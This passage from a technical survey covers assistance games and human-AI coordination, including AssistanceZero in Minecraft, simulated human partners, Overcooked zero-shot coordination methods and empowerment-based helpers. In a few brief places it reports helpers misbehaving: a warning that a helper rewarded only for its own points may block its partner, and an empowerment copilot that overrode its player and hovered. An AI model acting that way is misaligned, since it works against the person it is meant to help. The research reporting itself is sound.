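The joint reward depends on how many blocks the pair still has to place or break to finish the house. An action by either partner earns 1 point if it lowers this number and loses 1 point if it raises it. Blocks are unlimited, so the helper can't contribute by fetching materials and has to work out what to build.

Once the partner has outlined the foundation, the helper can dig it out without knowing much about the house, but it needs much more specific information to add the final decorations. The blueprints came from houses that people had designed freely for an earlier project, and the researchers kept some of them back for testing. The helper therefore trained on far fewer houses than the 10⁴⁰⁰ that are possible, and those houses shared many features.

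### Why the helper learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that makes an action more likely when it is followed by more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build houses when it was given the blueprint, but contributed nothing when it wasn't.

An action that is correct with probability p earns 2p − 1 points on average, so building is worthwhile only if p is above one half. At the start of training, the helper acts almost at random. If 1 placement in 20 is correct, placing a block earns −0.9 points on average, while standing still earns 0. The helper therefore learns to stop building before it learns to interpret the partner's actions. It then rarely places a block, so it has little chance to discover that a well-chosen one would earn points.

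The reward is also noisy. A placement that is correct 80 per cent of the time earns 0.6 points on average but loses a point one time in five. Because the reward is joint, the partner's points add more noise. If the helper places a wrong block and the partner then places five correct ones, the total is +4, which makes the helper's mistake hard for PPO to detect.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 versions of PPO. The worst did more damage than good, with a net contribution of −14 per cent. The best built 7 per cent of the house, but it earned points only for its own actions and had an extra training signal for choosing the right kind of block. The researchers warn that counting only the helper's own points could be dangerous, because the helper may gain by preventing its partner from placing blocks. When they also trained the best version to predict the blueprint, its contribution fell to 3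 per cent.

### Four predictions and a search

Laidlaw and colleagues instead developed *AssistanceZero*, which separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because it has the rules, which specify what each move does and what counts as winning. In the building game, what happens next also depends on the partner, and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint, so AssistanceZero has to predict both the partner's actions and the reward.

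A neural network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

- The *policy head* gives a probability for each action the helper could take.
- The *value head* estimates the reward still to come.
- The *goal head* gives the probability of each kind of block, or of empty space, in every cell of the finished house.
- The *partner-action head* gives a probability for each action the partner might take.

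The goal head needs only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, but it can't represent how cells depend on each other. If a wall is either all stone or all wood, the head can only give even odds for each cell separately. These separate probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of a single action, because the reward adds up cell by cell. Once the partner places a stone block, the network can revise its prediction for the whole wall.

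To choose an action, the helper uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates possible futures. Each simulation starts from the present and repeats three steps until it reaches a sequence of actions that the search hasn't tried before:

1. Choose the helper action with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for exploration.
2. Draw a partner action at random, using the probabilities from the partner-action head.
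3. Work out what the world would look like, and use the goal head to calculate the expected reward.

The network then evaluates the new position, and the search uses the result to update the estimated value of each helper action that led there. The bonus is

policy head's probability × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this action)

Suppose the search has made 16 tries from one position, and the policy head gives two actions a probability of 0.3 each. The search has tried the first nine times and estimates its value at 0.6, so its score is 0.6 + 0.3 × 4/10 = 0.72. It has tried the second once and estimates its value at 0.4, so its score is 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.0. The search tries the second action next, even though the first has the higher estimated value. After 100 simulations, the helper picks an action at random, favouring those the search tried most often.

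The network predicts the goal again after each simulated partner action, so the search can account for what the helper would learn by waiting. Suppose a cell has a 50 per cent chance of needing stone, and this rises to 95 per cent if the partner places stone there. The search then values the partner's action at 0.9 points. It would value the same action by the helper at 0, because the helper's own choice is no evidence about the blueprint.

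### Training the four heads

The helper improves by playing with a simulated partner. After each batch of play, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the average of this loss:

λ₁ × KL(search ‖ policy head)
+ λ₂ × (value head − actual reward to come)²
− λ₃ × log P(true blueprint)
+ λ₄ × KL(new goal prediction ‖ old goal prediction)
− λ₅ × log P(partner's actual action)

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the λs set the weight of each term. The first term trains the policy head to match the result of the search, so that the next search starts with better suggestions. The second corrects the value head. The third penalises the network for giving a low probability to the true blueprint, and the fifth does the same for the partner's actions. For a single cell, the unweighted penalty is 0.22 if the goal head gives the correct block a probability of 80 per cent, and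 2.3 if it gives 10 per cent.

The fourth term discourages sudden changes in the goal prediction, because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. The helper's contribution fell from 25 to 18 per cent of the house without this term, and to about zero without a memory of earlier steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods over 1,000 games, with houses that the helpers had never seen and a simulated partner that imitated people.

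| Helper | House completed | Partner's place and break actions | Share of house built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero reduced the number of actions its partner took by 21 per cent, and the pair completed more of the house. It did equally well when the policy head chose actions without a search, so the search mattered only during training.

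### What makes a good human model?

To build their human models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 games. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers compared three kinds of model:

- *Reward-maximising models* learn to build the house efficiently and use no human data. The researchers trained one with AlphaZero and one with a form of PPO that approximates a Boltzmann-rational person.
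- *Imitation models* learn to predict what the recorded people did next.
- *piKL models* start from an imitation model's predictions and use tree search to favour actions that earn more reward.

They scored each model's predictions by *cross-entropy*, the average of −log P(what the person did), so lower is better. They also let each model build alone and compared its progress with that of real people. The table gives results for the imitation and piKL models that used all 18 games.

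| Model | Cross-entropy for people building alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means the imitation model typically gave a probability of about 15 per cent to what the person did, compared with about 1 in 200,000 for the PPO model. Although the Boltzmann model is convenient for theory, this version of it described people building houses very poorly.

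The imitation model made the best predictions, yet it built much more slowly than the people it imitated. This is because the prediction test always puts the model in a situation that a real person reached. When the model builds alone, it has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, and the recordings may contain nothing similar. If it makes a serious mistake once every 50 steps and then takes another 50 steps to recover, it will spend half its time off course, although the mistakes themselves barely affect its prediction score.

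The two measures can move in opposite directions. When the imitation model no longer received the person's most recent actions as input, its cross-entropy worsened from 1.89 to 2.40, but the share of the house it completed in five minutes rose from 17 to 22 per cent.

The idea behind piKL came from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, who had seen the same weakness in board games. A leading imitation model for chess learned from about 10 million games by players rated 1900 to 1999, but it seemed to play below their level in all but the fastest games. Jacob and colleagues look for a policy π that earns a high reward while staying close to the imitation policy τ:

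maximise expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

For a single choice with known action values Q, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

If τ gives every action the same probability, this is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, the probabilities also depend on people's habits. Suppose an imitation model gives a 40 per cent chance to placing the next block and 60 per cent to wandering off, and placing the block is worth 1 point more. The chance of placing it rises to 64 per cent with λ = 1 and 83 per cent with λ = 0.5. The tree search in the Minecraft models solves a similar problem, but with the two policies swapped in the divergence.

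Adding search to the imitation model raised the share of moves it predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent in chess and from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent in Go. Many settings made the models both stronger and more accurate, which suggests that good players' moves reflect some planning that plain imitation misses. In Minecraft, search made predictions slightly worse but brought the model's pace close to that of real people. The similar pace is partly by design, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the search with human pace in mind. A stronger search completed 60 per cent of the house in five minutes and a weaker one 36 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for people.

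The researchers then trained a helper with each of eight human models and tested each helper with all eight. The piKL models produced the best helpers overall, and the reward-maximising models produced the worst. A likely reason is that a reward-maximising partner finishes nearly the whole house in five minutes, which leaves the helper little to do and few mistakes to learn from.

Unlike people, the piKL partner plans as if the helper will do nothing more, although it reacts to blocks the helper has already placed. It therefore never chooses an action to teach the helper something, though it may copy such actions from the recordings. In the terms used earlier for teaching, it is closer to a literal partner than a pedagogic one.

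### The study with people

For the final comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a helper by imitation. They first trained it on 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, then fine-tuned it on recordings of the experienced player helping people. With the piKL partner, this helper built about 3 per cent of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 241. AssistanceZero built 26 per cent and reduced them to 179.

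In a study that followed, sixteen people each practised on one house, then built the same house four more times, once alone and once each with the fine-tuned imitator, AssistanceZero and an expert human player. The order varied between participants because people get faster with practice, and nobody told them which helper they had. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, none of the helpers, including the human expert, had seen the houses before.

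| Helper | Average helpfulness rating out of 5 (with 90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned imitator | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. This evidence is modest because the study had only 16 participants and used a one-sided test (p < 0.05). The two artificial helpers differed more clearly in their ratings. But the fine-tuned imitator had only nine games of expert help to learn from, so its low rating may be due more to the lack of data than to imitation itself.

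Participants were especially impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it had built the walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, AssistanceZero began breaking the others. It did this because it treats a person's action as evidence about the whole blueprint, not because anyone had programmed the behaviour. This allows a person to correct several mistakes with one action.

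A company called Gensyn later turned the method into a public demonstration. *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft helper that retrained after each session with its user. *Introducing CodeAssist* describes a version for programming exercises, in which a fixed language model wrote the code and a small model used the lines that the user kept or deleted to learn when and how to step in. Neither announcement reports measurements, so they don't show whether the result holds outside the original study. Gensyn has discontinued both projects, according to *BlockAssist (Paused)* and *CodeAssist (Paused)*.

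### Testing human models by the helpers they produce

In a larger study, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of human model matters to real users. They trained several copies of a small language model as assistants, varying only the simulated user each copy practised with. Each simulated user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see, such as rewriting a text concisely, and other language models that knew the goal scored the conversation.

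One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person, which is the usual method. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people wrote in a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the study, 283 people then worked on a piece of writing and, at each turn, chose the one they preferred of two assistants' replies.

The assistant trained with the role-player won 51 per cent of its comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58 per cent against the original and 57 per cent against the assistant trained with the role-player.

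This didn't show in the training scores with the role-player. The assistant trained with the role-player improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to the role-player, but scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the fine-tuned user. Suh and colleagues argue that role-players are too cooperative and predictable, so the assistant never learns to deal with someone who leaves things out or expresses them badly. Using a larger language model as the role-player didn't significantly help, but a larger fine-tuned user produced a better assistant.

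These results support the lesson from Minecraft that helpers need to practise with partners who resemble people. Unlike in Minecraft, plain imitation was enough to produce a clear improvement, although Suh and colleagues didn't test imitation combined with planning. Their simulated conversations lasted at most five exchanges, whereas a Minecraft game could last 1,500 steps, so the imitator had much less time to drift from human behaviour. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) argues that in robotics, too, a realistic human model isn't necessarily a useful one for training.

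Human models can also become less accurate as the helper improves. People may behave differently with a good helper than with the poor one in the recordings, and Suh and colleagues list this as a limitation. The Minecraft recordings have a similar gap, because they show people only with an expert or with no helper.

### How unknown was the reward?

The only thing the Minecraft helper didn't know about the reward was which house its partner had been given, because it never saw the blueprint while it was working. Its designers fixed the scoring rule, so the helper never had to consider whether the partner cared about speed or cost. They trained it on the same kind of houses that they used for testing, which gave it the distribution of goals. They also used the true blueprint during training, both to calculate the reward and to correct the goal head.

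Learning how people act towards a known goal is much easier than inferring a reward from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't separate what people want from how they make mistakes without further assumptions. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this difficulty by telling people what to build. Because the blueprint is known, every recording shows how a person acts given a goal, and a model can learn people's typical mistakes. The method assumes that people pursue their own goals in the same way as goals a researcher assigns.

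The design also limited the kinds of mistake the study could test. Participants had the blueprint in front of them, so they could be slow or clumsy but were unlikely to be wrong about the goal. If someone built a larger window than the blueprint showed because they preferred it, the game would count that as an error. The results are good evidence that a helper can work with inexpert builders, but not that it could help someone who misunderstands the task or changes their mind about the house.

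Some later work drops the fixed set of goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) defines *open-universe assistance games*, using the example of a grocery assistant that can't know in advance which items a shop will have. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot arm that a person and a program control together. The program proposes likely goals for the current scene, infers which one the person intends and turns that goal into movements, which the person can override. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches someone assemble coloured blocks and has to produce its own hypotheses about the goal at every step. The helper is little use if it waits too long, but it may have to undo its work if it acts on a wrong guess.

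Other recent systems keep a fixed list of goals and plan more deliberately to learn which one the person has. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot searches through sequences of its own and the person's actions, as AssistanceZero does. To keep the search manageable, it considers only the five most likely actions at each step and looks four actions ahead, which gives up to 5⁴ = 625 sequences. It then weighs actions that are useful for several possible goals against actions that make the person's goal clearer.

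A robot needs a model of the human even when it has no list of possible goals. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build a structure together, and each has a private picture of how it should look from one side. The robot updates its belief about the person's picture after each action and message, which requires a model of what the person would do and say for each possible picture.

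## Working with partners never met before

Training a human model requires recordings of people, and the five builders in the Minecraft study can't represent everyone a helper might meet. Researchers can instead train the helper with simulated partners, using no human data, and then test it with strangers. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced the name *zero-shot coordination* for the problem of getting two agents to work well together from their first meeting, without having practised together or studied each other's play.

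The standard way to train a game-playing program is *self-play*, in which the program practises with copies of itself. In a cooperative game, this can produce habits that only the copies share. Suppose two agents each choose one of ten doors and score only if they choose the same one. Nine doors are plain and worth 1 point each, and the tenth is painted and worth 0.9. An agent that practises with its own copy settles on one plain door, since that scores 1 point every time. Another agent, trained separately in the same way, also settles on a plain door, but the two doors match only one time in nine. Together the agents average 0.11 points. They could have scored 0.9 by choosing the painted door, the only one both can single out.

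The usual test for this failure is *cross-play*, in which researchers pair agents that were trained separately (*Expected Return Symmetries*, 2025). A good cross-play score doesn't guarantee success with people, who never went through the same training. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) discusses whether the aim of doing well in cross-play coincides with the aim of working well with people.

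A habit like the choice of a plain door is a *convention*, one of several solutions that partners happen to settle on. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) separates conventions from behaviour that the task demands. If every partner an agent has met goes through the same door, that door is probably the only good one. If they are split between two doors, the agent should keep both in mind and watch which one a new partner uses.

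### The kitchen test

Most of the evidence comes from the cooking game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version as a test of coordination. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, and both receive 20 points. Each cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The five small kitchens test different aspects of coordination. In Coordination Ring, the cooks share a narrow loop and have to avoid each other, while in Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup alone.

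Carroll and colleagues trained some helpers only with other artificial agents, and another with a program that imitated people, based on about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people then each played with one of the helpers. The helper trained with the imitation program scored higher than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

The self-play helpers had habits that people didn't share. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring they usually played as if everyone would go round the loop in one direction, and they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. These habits hurt performance less with real people than with a simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is probably because people learn to work around them.

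The same kind of training had produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive game, a program scores 3 points against a perfect opponent and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it scores 8 points with a perfect partner but 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

### Private preferences that look like mistakes

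One remedy is to train the helper with many partners. *Fictitious co-play* trains several self-play agents from different random starts and keeps copies from earlier in their training to serve as weaker partners. But all of these agents are trained to get the highest score, and Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that people may also want something else.

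Suppose a kitchen serves onion and tomato soup for 20 points each, but the tomatoes are further away, so a pair needs 40 steps for an onion soup and 60 for a tomato soup. In 400 steps, they can deliver ten onion soups for 200 points or six tomato soups for 120. One cook likes tomatoes and values each tomato soup at an extra 15 points. Six tomato soups are then worth 210 points to that cook, who therefore always chooses tomatoes. These choices aren't random errors, but under a Boltzmann model based on the score alone, the 80 lost points would look like incompetence, represented by a low β. The helper does better to fetch tomatoes too, because any onions it fetches end up in the same pot, and a mixed soup is worth nothing.

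Yu and colleagues call the general model a *hidden-utility Markov game*. It is an MDP with two agents and two rewards. The helper maximises the task reward R_t, and the partner maximises R_w, which only the partner can see. R_w may be the task reward plus some private preferences, as with the cook who likes tomatoes. A solution is a pair of policies in which neither agent could increase its own reward by changing only its own policy.

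They use this model to produce a population of partners and train a helper to work with it:

1. List the events that can happen in the kitchen, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and give each a random weight. The weighted sum of events is one partner's hidden reward.
2. Train a partner to maximise that hidden reward, together with a temporary helper that maximises the score.
3. Do this for 36 sets of weights. Count how often each event happens in each partner's games, and keep the 18 partners whose counts differ most.
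4. Add 18 varied partners who care only about the score. Train the final helper with partners drawn at random from all 36, using the team's score as its reward.

Step 3 removes near-duplicate partners, because many different weights lead to the same behaviour. If two partners handle only onions, 30 and 29 per game, and a third handles only tomatoes, 18 per game, then only one of the onion cooks is needed. Keeping the duplicates reduced the helper's score in two of the three kitchens where Yu and colleagues tested this.

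The resulting helper did much better with unusual partners. With a scripted cook who only put tomatoes in the pot, the pair scored 278 points, while the best of three earlier methods scored 23. In onion-only kitchens, where preferences had less room to differ, the gains with programs that imitated people were small or absent. Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers (12 per kitchen, if divided evenly), who clearly preferred the new helper. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, only the new helper ever added tomatoes to a pot that a person had started filling with them. With people who preferred onions, it scored about as well as the others.

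### Working out what kind of partner this is

The final helper in this method has to use the game so far to judge what its partner is like, but its design doesn't specify how. Two later methods make this step explicit.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, sort partners into types. They record games between simulated agents and train a network to compress each agent's play into a few numbers that it uses to predict the agent's next actions. A clustering algorithm then groups similar styles into types. The helper, called TALENTS, practises with generated partners of each type and learns how to respond to each.

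With a new partner, every type predicts the partner's action at each step, and the helper raises the weight of the types that gave the real action a high probability. It also redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among all types, so that none falls close to zero. This rule, called *fixed share*, lets the helper change its mind quickly. Suppose the only types are an onion type, which gives fetching an onion a probability of 0.8, and a tomato type, which gives it 0.2. After a partner has fetched ten onions, it must fetch eleven tomatoes before an ordinary Bayesian update favours the tomato type. If the helper redistributes a tenth of the weight at each step, two tomatoes are enough.

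Li and colleagues tested TALENTS in harder kitchens, with two recipes and time limits on orders. With 12 simulated partners it had never met, it averaged 431 points over four kitchens. An earlier method that also generates partners averaged 323, and a helper trained directly on the population averaged 195. TALENTS came last in the Forced Coordination kitchen, with 28 points against 70 for the directly trained helper. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer account of the method, attributes this to practice with weak partners, who complete soups so rarely that the helper learns little from them. In a study with 119 people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives.

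The longer account also argues that, with a completely new kind of partner, the helper will do no worse than the best reply to the most similar known type. But the fixed-share guarantee only limits how badly the helper predicts the partner compared with the best sequence of known types, and good predictions from the wrong type can still lead to a poor reply.

*CooT* adapts to new partners without a list of partner types. Its designers trained 36 hidden-utility partners and the best reply to each, then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict what the best reply would do in a given state after reading recent games with the same partner. With a new partner, its weights stay fixed, but its choices change as it records more of their games. The record covers five games. Longer records made it do worse, perhaps because they included out-of-date behaviour.

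With unfamiliar simulated partners in five kitchens, *CooT* averaged 57 per cent of the score of an agent trained for that partner, compared with 44 per cent for the next best method. It kept improving for about 15 games, so it needs some shared experience to do its best. In Coordination Ring, 36 people each played eight consecutive rounds with each of four helpers. They averaged 63.5 points with *CooT* and 53.0 with the next best helper, and half chose *CooT* as the best partner.

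### Partners with blocked paths or slow reactions

Random event weights produce cooks with unusual tastes, but a weak partner may want nothing unusual. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, imitate weak play by penalising a partner for entering certain states. If the state is a spot beside the pot, the partner learns a roundabout way of cooking. The penalised reward is

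R(s, a, s′) − α × (1 if s′ is a blocked state, otherwise 0)

where α sets the size of the penalty. In practice, coming close to a blocked state also costs something. The partner knows which states are blocked, but the helper sees only the detours and keeps the ordinary score as its reward. It practises half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself. A blocked state amounts to a private preference against one place, so this method is close to the hidden-utility model, but nobody has to list the events that people might care about.

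A partner would be useless if it were blocked from the only spot where a cook can reach the onions. The method therefore estimates how much blocking each state would lower the reward and, as training goes on, picks the more damaging states less often. By the end of training, if blocking one state lowers the reward by 2 points more than blocking another, the method picks it only 14 per cent as often. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 119 when Kang and colleagues chose states with equal probability, and to 38 when they left out the blocked partners.

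The full method scored 316 in Coordination Ring, against 175 for the next best method, and 168 in Counter Circuit, against 107. But each method's helpers were paired with partners from other training runs of the same method, so the scores partly measure whether separate runs of a method produce agents with compatible habits. The study with 40 people is better evidence of how well a helper works with strangers. In that study, the new helper had the highest scores in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery.

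Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, model a partner's mistakes as the result of human physical limits. They divide the controls of Lunar Lander so that the partner fires the side thrusters and the helper fires the main engine, and neither can land the craft alone. Their simulated partners all share the same goal, but they see the craft as it was about a tenth of a second ago, need more time to press a key, and pause before the next decision. They also miss small changes. For example, a partner that notices speed changes of 10 per cent will register a change from 1.0 to 1.1 but not from 1.0 to 1.05. Each partner has its own delays and thresholds, which the researchers took from studies of human reaction and perception.

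Helpers trained with these partners averaged 251 points over four families of simulated partners, compared with 252 and 244 for two established methods. Every helper found the slow partners hardest to work with, and those partners differed from one another far more than partners in the other families. Nobody has yet tested the helpers with human teammates.

### Changing the kitchen as well

The kitchen helpers described so far all trained in the kitchens where they later worked. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies both the partner and the kitchen during training. Its method, CECP, first trains six self-play partners across randomly generated kitchens and saves each one early, midway and late in training. A helper then practises with all of these versions in the same range of kitchens. The helper also learns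 to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move.

Seventy-three people played with six helpers, including CECP, in one of two kitchens that CECP had not trained in. Four of the other five helpers had trained specifically for those kitchens, but CECP scored significantly higher than all of them. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

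This study gives the most direct evidence about skill. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the helper's internal activity whether a simulated partner came from early, middle or late training, and their accuracy improved as the game went on. The partner's skill also changed what the helper did. In one situation, the helper held an onion while the nearest pot contained one onion and a pot further away contained two. It used the nearest pot if the partner was well trained, because it could count on the partner to bring the last onion, but with a poorly trained partner it walked to the other pot and completed that soup itself. When people played, those classified as late-training partners from the helper's activity reported the most experience with the game, although the classification matched reported experience only loosely.

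A partner may also be out of sight. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains a helper that can see only part of the kitchen to estimate where its partner is and what the partner will do next. With 12 unfamiliar partners, the helper scored 249 points in an open kitchen and 126 in a ring-shaped one. The best earlier method scored 166 and 77.

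The scores in these studies aren't comparable with one another because the rules and game lengths differ, but their designs are.

| Method | What varies between training partners | People who played with the helper | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS (Li and colleagues) | Style of play | 119, in three kitchens | Training included weaker saved versions, with no separate test of skill |
| *CooT* | Private preferences | 36, in one kitchen | Tests used only fully trained partners |
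| State blocking (Kang and colleagues) | Places to avoid | 40, in five kitchens | Varied only through detours |
| Human-like limits (Simmons and colleagues) | Reaction time and perception | None | Varied through the limits |
| CECP (Zhang and colleagues) | Habits, kitchens and stage of training | 73, in two kitchens | Varied, with a test of the helper's response |

None of the studies deliberately compared skilled with unskilled human partners.

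### What a known score leaves out

Every method in the table trains its helper on the task's known score. The helper may not know its partner's preferences or skill, but it never has to work out the goal of the task, such as making soup. These methods therefore address partner error and private preferences, but not an unknown joint reward.

One of Yu and colleagues' scripted cooks only puts dishes on the counters. A helper that knows the goal is soup can treat the dishes as clutter and cook around them. But if the partner is actually laying a table, the same helper will undo the partner's work by taking the dishes to serve soup. Even with the cook who likes tomatoes, it is unclear whose reward should count. Yu and colleagues trained their helper on the score, but they treated people's opinions of the helper as the more fundamental measure, because a person with a preference may not be trying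 to get the highest score.

### Could a wide enough population replace reward inference?

A helper with a good reply to everything a partner might do arguably doesn't need to know why the partner does it. Carroll and colleagues remark that the simulated people don't have to be accurate, as long as together they cover the range of human behaviour. Yu and colleagues prove that some distribution of hidden rewards produces a population for which the best reply is also the best reply to real people, to within any margin you choose.

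That theorem shows that a suitable distribution exists but not how to find it, and it applies only to people who don't adapt to the helper. The lemma behind it states that some hidden reward accounts for any fixed behaviour. A constant reward already does that, so the lemma is little help to a designer choosing which weights to try.

When the joint reward is unknown, the training population has to include partners with different goals, and training has to score the helper by each partner's own goal. Suppose the population contains confused cooks and people laying tables, who all put dishes on the counters in the same way. If there are three confused cooks for every table-layer, training will teach the helper to make soup for both groups. The designer's choice of proportions then serves as what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. If the two groups behave differently at some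 point, the helper can learn to distinguish them, but this is reward inference inside a network. Training with a population can replace the explicit calculation, but the designer still has to decide which goals go with which behaviour.

The opposing view is that people behave unlike any simulated population of partners. Several of the researchers partly agree. Yang and colleagues call a finite set of partners inherently limited, and according to the longer account of TALENTS, the helper can generalise only to people who behave somewhat like its training data. Simmons and colleagues measured the gap by having 20 people play Lunar Lander alone. On 22 features of play, such as how long each key press lasted, the simulated partners with human-like limits were about 3.5 times as far from the people as two random halves of the human group were from each other. Ordinary artificial agents were about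 6.2 times as far. The sample was too small to give precise ratios, but the human-like limits clearly closed only part of the gap.

Yet helpers that practised only with simulated partners did better than their rivals in all four human studies in the table. The training population doesn't have to contain a person's exact behaviour if it contains a simulated partner for whom the same response works. More variety among the partners isn't reliably better. By one measure, the partners that Zhang and colleagues used for CECP varied less in the five standard kitchens than those of three rival methods, but CECP still did best with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people do differ in their conventions in an Overcooked study with 25 players, but a helper may need only a few of those differences in its training.

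Predicting which helper people will work well with is harder. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 participants, partly to find out whether rankings from cross-play hold for human partners. In the *CooT* experiments, rankings from simulated partners did not hold for people. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, a helper that simply copied recorded best replies averaged 26 points with simulated partners, while the helper trained by Yu and colleagues' method averaged 41. With people in the same kitchen, the copying helper scored 51.0 and the other helper 40.5.

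## Helping without estimating the reward

Most of the helpers described so far either know the reward or try to work it out. A helper that can do neither could still make it easier for its partner to get whatever the partner wants. In the maze, for example, it could unlock doors without knowing where the prizes are. This approach is attractive because a helper can't tell a partner's goals from its mistakes by behaviour alone, so every estimate of the reward depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

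*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions influence which future states come about. The calculation uses the mutual information between the partner's action B and a later state S′:

I(B; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | B)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about where the partner will end up, and the second is the uncertainty left after the observer sees the partner's move.

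Suppose the partner has four equally likely moves that lead to four different rooms. Knowing the move removes 2 bits of uncertainty about where the partner ends up. If two of the doors are locked, the partner reaches each open room a quarter of the time and stays where it is half the time, so knowing the move removes only 1.5 bits. A helper that maximises this number will unlock a door. Unlocking one restores the full 2 bits, because staying put counts as a fourth distinct outcome, so the helper has no reason to unlock the last door, even if the prize is behind it.

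Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced empowerment in 2005, defined it as the most information that any way of choosing actions could achieve:

empowerment(s) = max over p(B) of I(B; S′ | s)

With two locked doors, this is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which a partner would achieve by making the three outcomes equally likely. *Effective empowerment* uses the partner's actual policy instead. If the partner always pushes east, its effective empowerment is 0 no matter how many doors are open, because its moves are completely predictable.

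### The first tests with people

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses empowerment to train helpers. In its opening example, a robot controls four doors around a person. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so the robot opens one of those two and the fourth door. Opening the others would give the person no new outcomes.

They compared this approach with goal inference on a small grid where the helper could move heavy blocks that trapped a simulated person. The table shows the results when the person started in the centre with a block on every side.

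| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it with every cell as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further evidence, so both stayed stuck. The empowerment helper avoided this problem but was slower, and goal inference worked better when the list of goals was short and correct.

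For a harder task, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with a rough substitute that was quicker to compute. The helper simulates random actions from the current state and measures how widely the final positions vary. Twenty people played Lunar Lander with a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for this variance, and 17 per cent without it. With the bonus, the copilot learned to steady the craft. But both copilots also received a reward for landing at the right site, so the experiment doesn't show that empowerment is enough by itself. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

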